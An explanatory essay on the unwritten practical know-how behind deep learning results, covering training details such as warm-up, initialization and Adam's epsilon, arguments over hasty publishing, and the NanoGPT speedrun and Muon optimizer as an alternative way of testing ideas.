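# Unwritten know-how in deep learning and why published results are hard to build on

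## What a deep learning result depends on besides its main idea

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs that pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most research in the field appears as short papers. A typical paper proposes an idea, such as a new kind of layer or training procedure, and reports experiments in which the idea beats an existing method. The results also depend on many smaller choices, and the paper has room to describe only some of them. People who later try the idea sometimes get worse results than the paper reports, and it can be hard to tell why.

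### From an idea to a table of results

Language models are networks that predict the next piece of a text. A researcher who has thought of a new layer for them also needs a network to put the layer in, a large body of text, and a way to train the network.

Training is a loop. The network makes predictions on a small batch of text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. Calculus gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop repeats with a new batch. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts from each weight its gradient times a fixed number called the learning rate. Most people who train language models use Adam, an optimizer from 2014 that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

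A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the batch size, whereas the weights are learned during training. Theory gives little help in choosing hyperparameters, so researchers tune them by training a network with each of several settings and keeping whichever does best on validation data, text that they held back from training for this purpose. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the computation they spend on trying them. A separate portion of the text, the test data, should stay unused until the final score.

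*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared Adam with several simpler optimizers on language models with 160 million weights, which is small by current standards. Finding good hyperparameters for all the optimizers took 582 complete training runs. Orvieto and Gower note that most academics who study optimizers cannot afford work like this.

Even with the same hyperparameters, two runs end at slightly different scores because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so careful researchers repeat the final runs with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Using three seeds, Orvieto and Gower found that Adam reached a perplexity of 21.86 ± 0.21, while Signum, a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, reached 23.23 ± 0.16. Perplexity measures how poorly a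 model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The gap of 1.37 is several times the spread, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation, though it could have explained a gap of 0.2.

Our imagined researcher also needs a baseline, the existing method to compare the new one with. Here the baseline is the same network without the new layer, and the result may depend on how well the researcher tuned it. The comparison usually uses a benchmark, a public dataset or set of tasks with agreed scoring, so that readers can compare results across papers. The choice of baseline depends on the prior art, the earlier work that a new paper should be compared with and distinguished from.

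If a network with a new layer performs better but also includes two other changes, the improvement could come from any of the three. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove one part and train the network again. Orvieto and Gower, for instance, removed a correction that Adam applies in its early steps, and the final score barely changed.

The experiments end up as a table with a few rows, usually with the new method in the last one. The table leaves out the settings that failed and most of the choices that the researcher made without much thought, such as how the code shuffles the data or which version of a software library it runs on. Such a choice is an incidental detail if it affects the result but the paper does not present it as part of the idea.

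### How the paper gets published

In machine learning, conferences have much of the importance that journals have in other sciences, and they set deadlines for papers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, required full papers by 6 May 2026 and scheduled decisions for 24 September, according to its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). Results from experiments that finish after the deadline can't be included in the submitted version. Many authors also post a preprint, a public copy that has not been reviewed, so an idea may be widely used before any reviewer has finished assessing it.

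The rules of NeurIPS (2026) are fairly typical. They limit the main text to nine pages, including figures and tables. Experimental details usually go into an appendix, and code into a separate file. The organizers encourage but don't require authors to submit code, and they tell reviewers that reading the supplementary material is optional.

The reviewers are volunteers, and many have their own papers under review at the same conference. They do not learn the authors' names. Each reviewer rates the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors may reply in writing and include new results, but they cannot revise the paper at that stage. An area chair, who oversees the reviews for a group of papers, then weighs the discussion and decides with a more senior colleague whether to accept the paper. Researchers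 often revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. Some journals take papers all year, and papers published in three of them can also be presented at NeurIPS (2026) in December.

This process doesn't require anyone to rerun the experiment, so whoever wants to use the idea has to do it. They can do it in two quite different ways.

Reproducing a result means obtaining it with the authors' own code and data, while reimplementing a method means rebuilding it from the paper's description without their code. Reproduction keeps every incidental detail, including those nobody has noticed. When people reimplement a method, they have only the details the paper mentions and fill the gaps from habit. A result can therefore be fully reproducible and still fail to appear when another group reimplements the method. Published sources use these words loosely. NeurIPS, for example, covers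 both activities when it asks authors for information "sufficient for the reproduction of results" and counts either the code or a description of it as a way to provide that information.

### Five examples of folk knowledge

People fill the gaps with folk knowledge, the practical know-how about training networks that spreads through talk, code and habit and that papers seldom set out. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made early use of the term for machine learning in "A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning" (2012), where he tried to write some of this knowledge down as twelve lessons because textbooks mostly left it out. About a decade later, Google's guide to tuning still described the working recipes as "rarely documented", and they had to be gathered from blog posts, social media and the appendices of papers.

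Some of this know-how may be tacit knowledge, skill that its holder cannot fully put into words. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) could not easily quantify the effort that went into choosing which range of hyperparameters to search, because their first guesses came from experience with similar networks. Much of the other know-how can be stated in a sentence, if somebody thinks to write it down.

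A deep learning result can depend on learning-rate warm-up, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over the first stretch of training. The reason has to do with the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a stable step can be. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, the gradient is λw, so a step of SGD with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). If η is larger than 2/λ, that factor is below −1, and w changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes the same kind of threshold in real networks, where it moves during training. A rate slightly above it may cause only a brief spike in the loss, while a rate far above it can ruin the run. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) reports that curvature tends to fall along with the loss early in training, which makes room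 for larger steps. Practitioners had already relied on warm-up for years without an agreed explanation. They still have no standard length for it, and Google's engineers report that some models need 100 steps and others more than 40,000.

The scale of the initial weights can also determine whether a network learns at all. If each layer changes the size of the signal by a factor β, then L layers change it by β to the power L. An older rule gave the random starting weights a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that networks that set negative signals to zero need a variance of 2/n. Over 30 layers, the older rule shrinks the signal in these networks by a factor of about 33,000. The 30-layer network that they trained with the older rule never learned anything, while the same network with the new rule did. At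 22 layers both rules worked. Software libraries now often offer more than a dozen such rules, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests much smaller starting weights than usual. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, these lowered the loss by only 0.003, and one could reasonably have dropped the idea. But the layers that rescale signals inside the network contain a small constant, usually 10⁻⁵, and the smaller starting weights had made the signals so small that this constant dominated them. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹² lowered this model's loss by about 0.038, but did almost nothing for a model with ordinary starting weights.

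Gradient clipping limits the damage from an occasional batch whose enormous gradient could throw the weights far off course in one step. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a threshold, the code shrinks it to the threshold and keeps the gradient's direction. Orvieto and Gower write that every language-model pipeline uses some form of clipping. In their own runs, it improved the final perplexity of plain SGD from 53.62 to 37.76. But setting the threshold too low does harm. Google's engineers point out that clipping more than half of the steps amounts to a strange way of lowering the learning rate.

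Adam's epsilon is the most obscure of the five. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε). The constant ε prevents division by zero, and *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports that standard Adam broke down without it in all three settings the paper covers. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam behaves like an older optimizer that does not adapt its steps to each weight. The usual default is 10⁻⁸. Choi and colleagues found well-known papers with values up to eight orders of magnitude away from the default, and eight papers on optimizers that did not report the value. Reporting "default settings" would not have identified the value either, because defaults differ between software libraries. TensorFlow, a widely used one, sets ε to 10⁻⁷ by default, and its documentation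 suggests 1.0 or 0.1 for one image network.

Orvieto and Gower varied ε from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵ with hardly any effect, but at 10⁻³ Adam's perplexity rose to 23.34, about the same as Signum's, which erased Adam's advantage. Anyone who tested only values of 10⁻⁶ and below would conclude that the choice of ε hardly matters. *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) offers a reason why lowering ε has so little effect, which is that at common learning rates, small oscillations in the gradient keep √v from falling much below 10⁻⁸, at least in small, high-precision experiments. Very large models, however, can need a smaller ε than the default, according to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024).

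The last example is the choice of when to stop training. If researchers stop too early, the network has not learned all it could. If they train too long on limited data, it may start to memorize the training examples, and its score on new data gets worse. The stopping point also affects comparisons. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, Adam needed only three quarters of the training to match Signum's final score, so a study that gave Adam that much and Signum the full length would have reported a tie. The choice also depends on the learning rate. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* describes how a researcher who tries only learning rates that are too small may wrongly conclude that the network needs a very long run.

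Suppose a second group rebuilds the imagined layer from the paper's nine pages and sees no improvement. The layer may help only in the network where its inventor first tried it. Or the group may have warmed up the learning rate for 1,000 steps when the layer needed 40,000, or kept a default constant that the inventor changed but forgot to mention. The group would see the same poor result in each case, so they couldn't tell from it whether the idea was at fault or a detail was missing.

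## The view that hurried papers make the field lose knowledge

Some researchers think the way the field publishes makes failures like this common. In their view, papers come out before the authors have worked out or written down what made a method work, and others then have to rediscover it or do without it. The best-known statements of this view date from 2017 and 2018. It reappeared in 2025 and 2026 in a number of position papers, which argue for a change in the field instead of presenting a new method.

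### The "alchemy" talk

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received the "test of time" award, for an influential older paper, at the conference now called NeurIPS. In their award talk, they compared machine learning to alchemy, saying that the field got practical results but its understanding of its techniques was falling further behind. A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they hadn't meant the word as an insult. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*.

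One of Rahimi and Recht's examples was a training run that went wrong after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The new rounding changed Adam's β₂ setting, the share of the running average v that Adam keeps at each step, from 0.999 to 1. With β₂ at 1, v stays at its starting value of zero, and the correction that Adam applies in its early steps divides by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded in the addendum that this was an ordinary software bug. They considered two other cases worse, both from TensorFlow's public list of problems, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

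They also brought up batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. They admired how well it worked but said they didn't understand why.

According to the addendum, people adjust the design of a network until SGD or Adam can train it, so they in effect select networks that suit those optimizers. A new optimizer can then lower the training loss faster but do worse on test data. If that is right, someone who tries a better optimizer on existing networks may find that it does worse, and no paper will contain the reason.

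As a remedy, Rahimi and Recht wanted simple, controlled experiments like those physicists run, more than new theorems. "We're asking for more effort in justification, not less invention," they wrote, and they explicitly did not ask the field to slow down. So their talk supports the claim that deep learning relies on recipes nobody can explain, but they didn't blame haste for this.

### Papers that credit the wrong part

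In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) address haste more directly, writing that the literature "moves fast at the expense of accepting flawed works". They describe four patterns: authors pass off speculation as explanation, fail to identify where an improvement came from, use mathematics to impress, and use words misleadingly.

Batch normalization is their main example of speculation. Its inventors said that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly the change in the signals reaching a layer while the network learns. They never said how to measure that change. Other papers repeated the explanation as well known, though later work suggests it may be wrong. The term also made older knowledge harder to find. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for something else, but a Google Scholar search for it came to list the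 batch normalization paper first.

The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about convex (bowl-shaped) losses, although the paper was mainly about neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was incorrect. People could use Adam just as well without the theorem, but the theorem didn't explain why Adam works.

Papers' failure to identify the source of a gain best explains how the field could lose practical knowledge. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of language models by Melis and colleagues. A series of papers had credited their improvements to complicated new network designs, but Melis and colleagues found that the improvements came from better hyperparameter tuning. When they compared the designs on equal terms, the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the field might have gained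 more from the details of the tuning. The people who did the tuning had useful knowledge, but their papers focused on the designs. Readers who trusted those papers would have copied unnecessary designs without learning which settings had produced the gains.

Reviewing can encourage this. Suppose a group tries three new ideas together and the score goes up, but only one of them is responsible. If the group runs ablations and reports them honestly, its paper has one simple idea and two failures, whereas without the ablations it has three new ideas and the same score, which may look like more work even though it took less. Lipton and Steinhardt therefore want reviewers to ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They don't think ablation is always the solution, since it can require too much computation and there are other ways to understand a method.

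They speculate about the causes. Strong results may make authors feel they can get away with weak arguments. The field has grown quickly since about 2012, so there are fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and inexperienced ones may be more likely to demand a new design. The press and investors reward exciting claims. Conference reviewing usually has a single round, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure that anyone will fix the flaws before the next conference, and may decide that accepting it is best.

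Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that their case is not a balanced assessment of the field, that standards of reproducibility had improved greatly over the previous decade, and that they had fallen into the same patterns themselves. They took their examples mainly from their own papers and those of established researchers, to spare students, so the examples can't show how common the problems are. They also accept that publishing quickly can be worth the drawbacks. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning for images combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. Waiting for the ablations might still have been a mistake, because the result was so important and the experiments so expensive. But they think that in many other cases, meeting their standards would take only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

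### Why authors don't spend the extra days

*Winner's Curse?* (Sculley et al., 2018) argues that experimental rigor had not kept up with the pace of new results, and that this had slowed progress in some cases. It points to incentives that reward winning a comparison more than understanding it. Under such incentives, an author with one week left before a deadline would have reason to spend it tuning the new method, which may raise its reported score. An ablation won't raise the score and may show that half the method is useless, while better tuning of the baseline can only make the new method look less impressive.

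*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is about explanation more than experiments. It compares poor explanation to the debt programmers run up when they write software quickly and leave the cleanup for later. Suppose N researchers all want to understand each other's work. Each spends effort a on explaining their own idea and effort b on understanding each of the others, so the total effort per person is roughly a + bN. An author who puts more into a can lower b for everyone else. With 100 readers, 20 extra hours of writing save time overall if each reader saves more than 12 minutes. But the author has to do the extra work, and other people get the benefit. As the field grows, bN comes to dominate, and people cope by specializing until they can no longer easily build on each other's work.

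They also observe that some researchers know a much better version of an idea than the public one, and often keep it to themselves because they couldn't publish it in the usual way. Folk knowledge can build up like this even among people who would gladly share it.

Olah and Carter doubt that bad motives, such as wanting to look clever or hold back competitors, are the main reason. In their experience, most good researchers don't think that way. Even without deadlines, researchers would still have little to gain from taking time away from new results, and people who would like to explain research for a living would still have no career path, because others don't see it as a real contribution.

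### From a deadline to a dropped idea

These writers' arguments can be combined to explain how a hurried paper leads to a lost idea, though no single writer sets out every step. Researchers close to a deadline write up their method quickly and leave out details that matter. Another group tries the method without those details and gets a poor result. It either publishes nothing or uses its weak version as a baseline in a paper about something else. Other researchers conclude that the idea doesn't work and drop it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

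Researchers have observed these omissions. Choi and colleagues found eight optimizer papers that gave no value for Adam's epsilon. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, write that some details commonly appear only in the code because of page limits, and that the code sometimes differs from what the paper describes. They have also seen authors barely mention tricks that raise a benchmark score, such as combining the outputs of several models.

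The claim that haste causes the omissions is an inference. A nine-page limit would make authors leave out details however much time they had, and an author who hides a trick may just want a better score. The closest to direct evidence comes from Hicsonmez and colleagues, who list "no time to polish" among the three main reasons they have come across for not releasing code or data.

Experiments like the one with He and colleagues' 30-layer network leave little doubt that a missing detail can make a sound method fail. It is harder to establish what happens when people reimplement real papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers, in which a paper's clarity, including its implementation details, was the best predictor of success. This fits the argument, but authors who write clearly may also run more careful experiments.

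Failures are likely to go unpublished. According to *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), a convincing negative result has to rule out a mistake in the code, poor optimization, an unfair baseline and lack of effort, which is more than a group reporting a success usually has to do. The same work reports that researchers often omit unsuccessful experiments and that different groups keep rediscovering common failures, but it gives no figures for how often.

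*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. That may well be true, but weak baselines alone could produce many of the reported wins.

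Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. A 2024 paper presented a new optimizer that seemed to beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the comparison used a badly tuned version of the older optimizer, but thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it and documented the finding only on Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little published evidence about what happens to criticism after a paper comes out.

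The last step, that researchers drop a sound idea, is mostly inferred. In the optimizer case, the unpublished finding counted against a new idea rather than in favor of an old one. Researchers also don't always abandon a method when its results can't be reproduced. Schaeffer and colleagues mention Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. One of its two authors later said publicly that the results were not reproducible, yet the method has nearly 14,000 citations.

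Sound ideas that everyone gave up on should be hard to find, because such an idea would look just like a bad one until somebody made it work. Lee points out that if a group tries something, fails and publishes nothing, later groups can't know that they are repeating the attempt. The very small starting weights that Hang and colleagues tested could easily have been one of these abandoned ideas.

### What the critics think has become worse

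Researchers have continued to complain about the field's lack of understanding since the talk. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) again describes systems with remarkable abilities and the field's limited knowledge of how or why they work. The recent position papers add that several conditions behind the problem have worsened.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, calculate that the number of AI papers per faculty member more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year. Bigger research groups could explain part of this rise without anyone writing faster. Chen and colleagues also say that AI research often goes out of date in less than seven months, while each conference meets once a year. A rejected paper may no longer be new enough for the next conference, so authors take a risk by holding a paper back to run more experiments.

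In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, simple methods have become harder to publish, even when they beat the best existing results, because reviewers complain that they lack novelty. Authors respond by making their methods more complicated than necessary, which makes them harder to reproduce. The share of papers with public code also fell in 2025, after years of growth. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, calls the preference for large and elaborate work a "complexity premium" and fears that some simple ideas "never leave the drawing board", but gives no examples.

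Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, tried to measure writing quality. On a standard readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier to read, NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Sensational language became about 50% more frequent between 2015 and 2024. However, ratings of the same abstracts by six language models showed no decline, and even some improvement after 2022. The results are also hard to connect to missing know-how, because the study covers titles and abstracts, where readers wouldn't expect to find details such as the learning-rate schedule.

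In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) argues that the way researchers describe their results has not improved much. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, checking whether the model with the better average had more than a negligible lead, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would still lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, that model failed at least one test. Researchers have known about such weaknesses for years, and Oh concludes that conferences will have to change their rules because individual authors can't change the custom alone.

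AI tools that help write papers are a newer worry. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that once a competent researcher can turn an idea into a manuscript in days, employers and colleagues will expect more papers instead of deeper ones. Many of these papers would be correct but add little. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and Lee thinks language models have added to the pressure by making manuscripts easier to produce.

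But Lee also sees a use for the same models. People had little reason to publish failures when nobody had time to read them, but a language model could search thousands of such reports before a researcher commits months to an idea. Lee has not tested this, and warns that a flood of careless reports could be worse than having none. The proposal sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases that could be either. Many failed reimplementations would probably fall into the last category, so the reports would need to include the settings each group tried.

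## The view that open competition sorts good ideas from bad

Some researchers agree that deep learning relies on recipes nobody can fully explain, but they don't think the field loses much by this. They care whether other people can try a method and see it work. In their view, if data and code are public, useful methods should spread even when their papers are hasty, and a method that hardly anyone can get to work was probably not worth much.

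### LeCun's reply to the "alchemy" talk

LeCun agreed with Rahimi and Recht that understanding is worth having, but said that inventing new methods, "and yes, new tricks", was also an important goal. He argued that people have almost always built a technology before they had the theory to explain it. Steam engines, for instance, came before thermodynamics.

LeCun also believed that insisting on theory had already done the field great harm. Machine learning researchers had largely given up on neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well on some problems. One reason was that, unlike methods with convex losses, neural networks had no guarantee that training would reach a good solution. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from LeCun's comparison of people who use only the methods that theory covers to someone who searches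 for lost keys where the light is good.

LeCun and the critics both think the field can drop a sound idea. The critics blame missing details, while LeCun blamed researchers who distrusted a method because they couldn't prove things about it.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was pedagogy, not a lack of theory. The simple experiments that he and Recht had asked for were meant to help researchers explain to each other what they had learned. Rahimi suggested that LeCun had probably become so good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, and that the work looks like magic to a newcomer without that experience.

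LeCun's argument is a good reason not to wait for theory, but it gives no way to tell the good tricks from the bad, and researchers publish plenty of both.

### Shared data, shared code and public challenges

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician Donoho argues that AI has advanced so quickly because machine learning adopted "frictionless reproducibility" earlier and more fully than other fields. The three ingredients of frictionless reproducibility are "data sharing, code sharing, and competitive challenges" (quoted in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms*, 2023).

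Shared data lets everyone test their methods on the same examples. Shared code lets a researcher reproduce somebody else's result, including its incidental details. A challenge adds a public task with an agreed score, so people can see whether a change helped. Someone can then download the leading entry, change one thing, see the new score the same day and post the result for the next person to improve. Rivals check each other's claims because they want to build on them. More users also find more ways for a method to fail, so researchers either fix it or give up on it early.

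Donoho credits these practices with the striking progress in AI. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because computing power and investment also grew enormously over the same years. *Data Science at the Singularity* mentions that the change "erases memories of much that came before", which might trouble people who worry about lost knowledge.

The article appeared in a journal in 2024 with 16 discussions, listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). One of them, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", is by Ben Recht, who also co-wrote the "alchemy" talk. Recht has elsewhere summed up the field's method in a joke: "Artificial intelligence advances by inventing games and gloating to goad others to play." The joke is compatible with his criticism of alchemy, because a contest can show that a method works even if no one knows why.

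### When it makes sense to drop a delicate idea

Suppose two optimizers can save the same amount of training time, but one does so at half of the settings a user might reasonably try and the other at only one setting in fifty. If a fraction p of the settings work and someone tries k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With five tries, this is 97% for the first optimizer and less than 10% for the second. Even with 50 tries, it is only about 64% for the second.

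The second optimizer is therefore worth much less to most people, even though its best results are just as good. A company that can afford only one full run of a very large model may not want it at all. People who try such a method, fail and move on may be making a sensible decision.

If the good settings are different for every network, each user has to search for them again, and no paper can spare them the work. But a delicate method can become robust if the same rare setting works almost everywhere, because a paper can state that setting in a single sentence. The rule for starting weights from He and colleagues is an example, since anyone who knows it can apply it in a line of code. It would have been wrong to conclude from failures under the older rule that such deep networks were too delicate to bother with.

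The comparison also has to be fair, and an equal number of tries doesn't guarantee this. If a researcher tests 20 settings of Adam and 20 of a new optimizer, the 20 for Adam come from a range that thousands of earlier users have narrowed down. Those users have also worked out how long to warm up the learning rate and when to clip the gradient, and if Rahimi and Recht are right, the networks themselves have been adapted to suit Adam. Adam may look robust partly because people already know which settings to try. So the robustness argument is convincing when people have spent about as long tuning both methods, but much weaker when one has had years more tuning.

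Authors can also bias the comparison in favor of their own method by tuning it much harder than the baseline. Keller Jordan, a researcher who works on fast training, thinks this is what usually happens. Many papers have announced an optimizer that beats AdamW, the now standard version of Adam, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Almost nobody uses these optimizers. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and would be glad to save some of it, so Jordan thinks the fault lies in the research, most often in badly tuned baselines. Jordan proposes testing new methods in a public contest, where the baseline is the previous record and other people have already tried hard to improve it.

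### What Muon does to a gradient

The main example of this approach is the optimizer Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released through a blog post and public code instead of a conference paper. Muon treats all the weights that connect one layer to the next as a single matrix, or grid of numbers, instead of adjusting each weight separately as the optimizer Adam does.

The gradient for these weights is a matrix too. Any matrix M can be split into M = USVᵀ, where U and V contain sets of perpendicular directions and S contains a strength, called a singular value, for each of them. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients and replaces that average with approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions but gives them all a strength of 1. In language models, a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest and dominate the steps that SGD and Adam take. Jordan speculates that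 the weak directions also matter for learning, and that Muon works well because it lets them contribute more.

Computing the split exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead divides the matrix by its overall size, so that every strength lies between 0 and 1. It then repeats the following calculation five times, starting with the result as X:

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

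This leaves the directions unchanged and changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Over five rounds, a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.699, while a strength of 1 becomes 0.696, so a hundredfold difference almost disappears. Jordan's group chose a, b and c to raise the weak directions quickly. The results are not exactly 1, but the group found that this hardly affected training. For the small language model they worked with, the extra arithmetic was about 0.7% of the total.

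Carlson and colleagues had used a step similar to the one in Jordan's Muon optimizer in 2015, and Tuddenham and colleagues proposed another version in 2022. In Tuddenham's best experiments, however, well-tuned SGD with a running average did better, so a reader would have had good reason to ignore the idea. Muon averages the gradients before evening out the strengths, rather than after, as Tuddenham's version did. It also uses the fast approximation, which Jordan's group took from a draft by Bernstein and Newhouse about a different optimizer. The group writes that Muon would have been too slow to be useful without it.

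Muon's public write-up also gives practical advice that nobody could get from the formula. For example, Muon works best if AdamW still trains the network's input and output layers, and existing theory doesn't seem to explain why the output layer needs this. A contributor, Vlado Boza, found that Muon does better when it handles three particular matrices separately, although many programs store them as one.

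### A race to train a small language model

Jordan's contest is called the NanoGPT speedrun, after the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. Its code and records are in a public repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed portion of web text falls to 3.28. The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. Better tuning and one change to the network cut this to 31.4 minutes, and in October 2024 Muon reduced it to 24.9. By October 2025, the record was about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

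The rules fix the chips, the stream of text and the target, and since 2025 they have banned some software settings that are slow to prepare. Contestants can change anything else, including the network, the optimizer and the batch size. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that the code uses. To rule out a lucky seed, contestants must submit enough runs to show at a significance level of 0.01 that their average loss meets the target.

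Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so if a better-tuned AdamW could learn just as much from each step, a contestant could set a record by switching back to it. Seven different people set the 12 records that followed Muon's introduction, and none of them did this. Jordan concludes that people don't have to trust Muon's inventor, as long as they believe that some contestants know how to tune AdamW and want to win. According to varunneal, a contributor who has written about later versions of Muon, Jordan sees no connection between publishing good-looking results about an optimizer and whether it works, and trusts only speedruns.

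This is better evidence than a table in which the inventor tuned both methods, but it depends on somebody having seriously tried AdamW. The records don't show whether anyone did, because they include only attempts that set a record. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that rearranges the contest's code to make comparisons easier, notes that the best recorded time with AdamW is still about 31 minutes. That time predates nearly all the other improvements, so the records don't show how fast AdamW would be with a modern network. Contestants have also spent a long time adjusting the rest of the program to Muon, so AdamW would now have the same disadvantage that new optimizers usually have against Adam.

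The contest also measures only the final run, and contestants can spend as long as they like finding the settings for it. A method that is very sensitive to its settings could win, so a record is weak evidence of robustness. Contestants can check their settings against the same text that determines the score, so some of the gains might be specific to that text.

Public code doesn't prevent mistakes either, though it can help people find them. In 2025, a contestant's statistical tests showed that at least two records, and probably four in a row, had an average loss of 3.281, narrowly missing the target. The organizers hadn't required statistical tests for these records because the changes affected only how efficiently the program ran. Jordan thinks the cause was probably a change Jordan made to some rounding constants while retiming an earlier record, believing it could only help. The records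 were allowed to stand.

The repository preserves every detail of a winning program, but often with little explanation. A typical entry reads "Lower logit softcap from 30 to 15", with no reason given. In late 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* told readers that they had to look for the latest updates in a list of proposed code changes, because the repository's owner was inactive. So the contest has folk knowledge too, although a patient reader can find much of it in the code.

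The record has since fallen much further. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) describes cutting it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of text. This gain doesn't show that the same hints would help a model thousands of times larger.

Jordan admits that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work at larger scales, but offers evidence that others do. Jordan scaled up an early version of the program to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times the size of the contest's model. The larger model matched the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a test of commonsense reasoning. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for the older program. A related contest, nanochat, accepts a change only if it works for models of several depths.

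Prime Intellect describes another version of the speedrun, which fixes the network and the data and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. The goal is to reach the target in the fewest steps, so faster code gives no advantage. In 2026, Prime Intellect's AI agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the best human record. The agents were very good at tuning and at combining known methods but had trouble coming up with new ones. Using agents for tuning could make fair comparisons easier, since they could tune an old optimizer as thoroughly as a new one.

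### From the contest to large models

Companies that train large models risked their own money when they decided whether to use Muon. Engineers at Essential AI found in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that it gave a better tradeoff between computation and training time than AdamW. The advantage was clearest with very large batches, which let a company spread the work over more chips. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that Muon is worth about as much as doubling the available computation. More closely controlled tests have found smaller gains, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* puts the speedup from new optimizers at only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

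In 2025, two Chinese companies used Muon to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. NVIDIA now supports Muon in its training software and lists the newer GLM-5 as another model trained with it. These models compete with each other, and their developers would have had little reason to choose Muon out of loyalty to its inventors.

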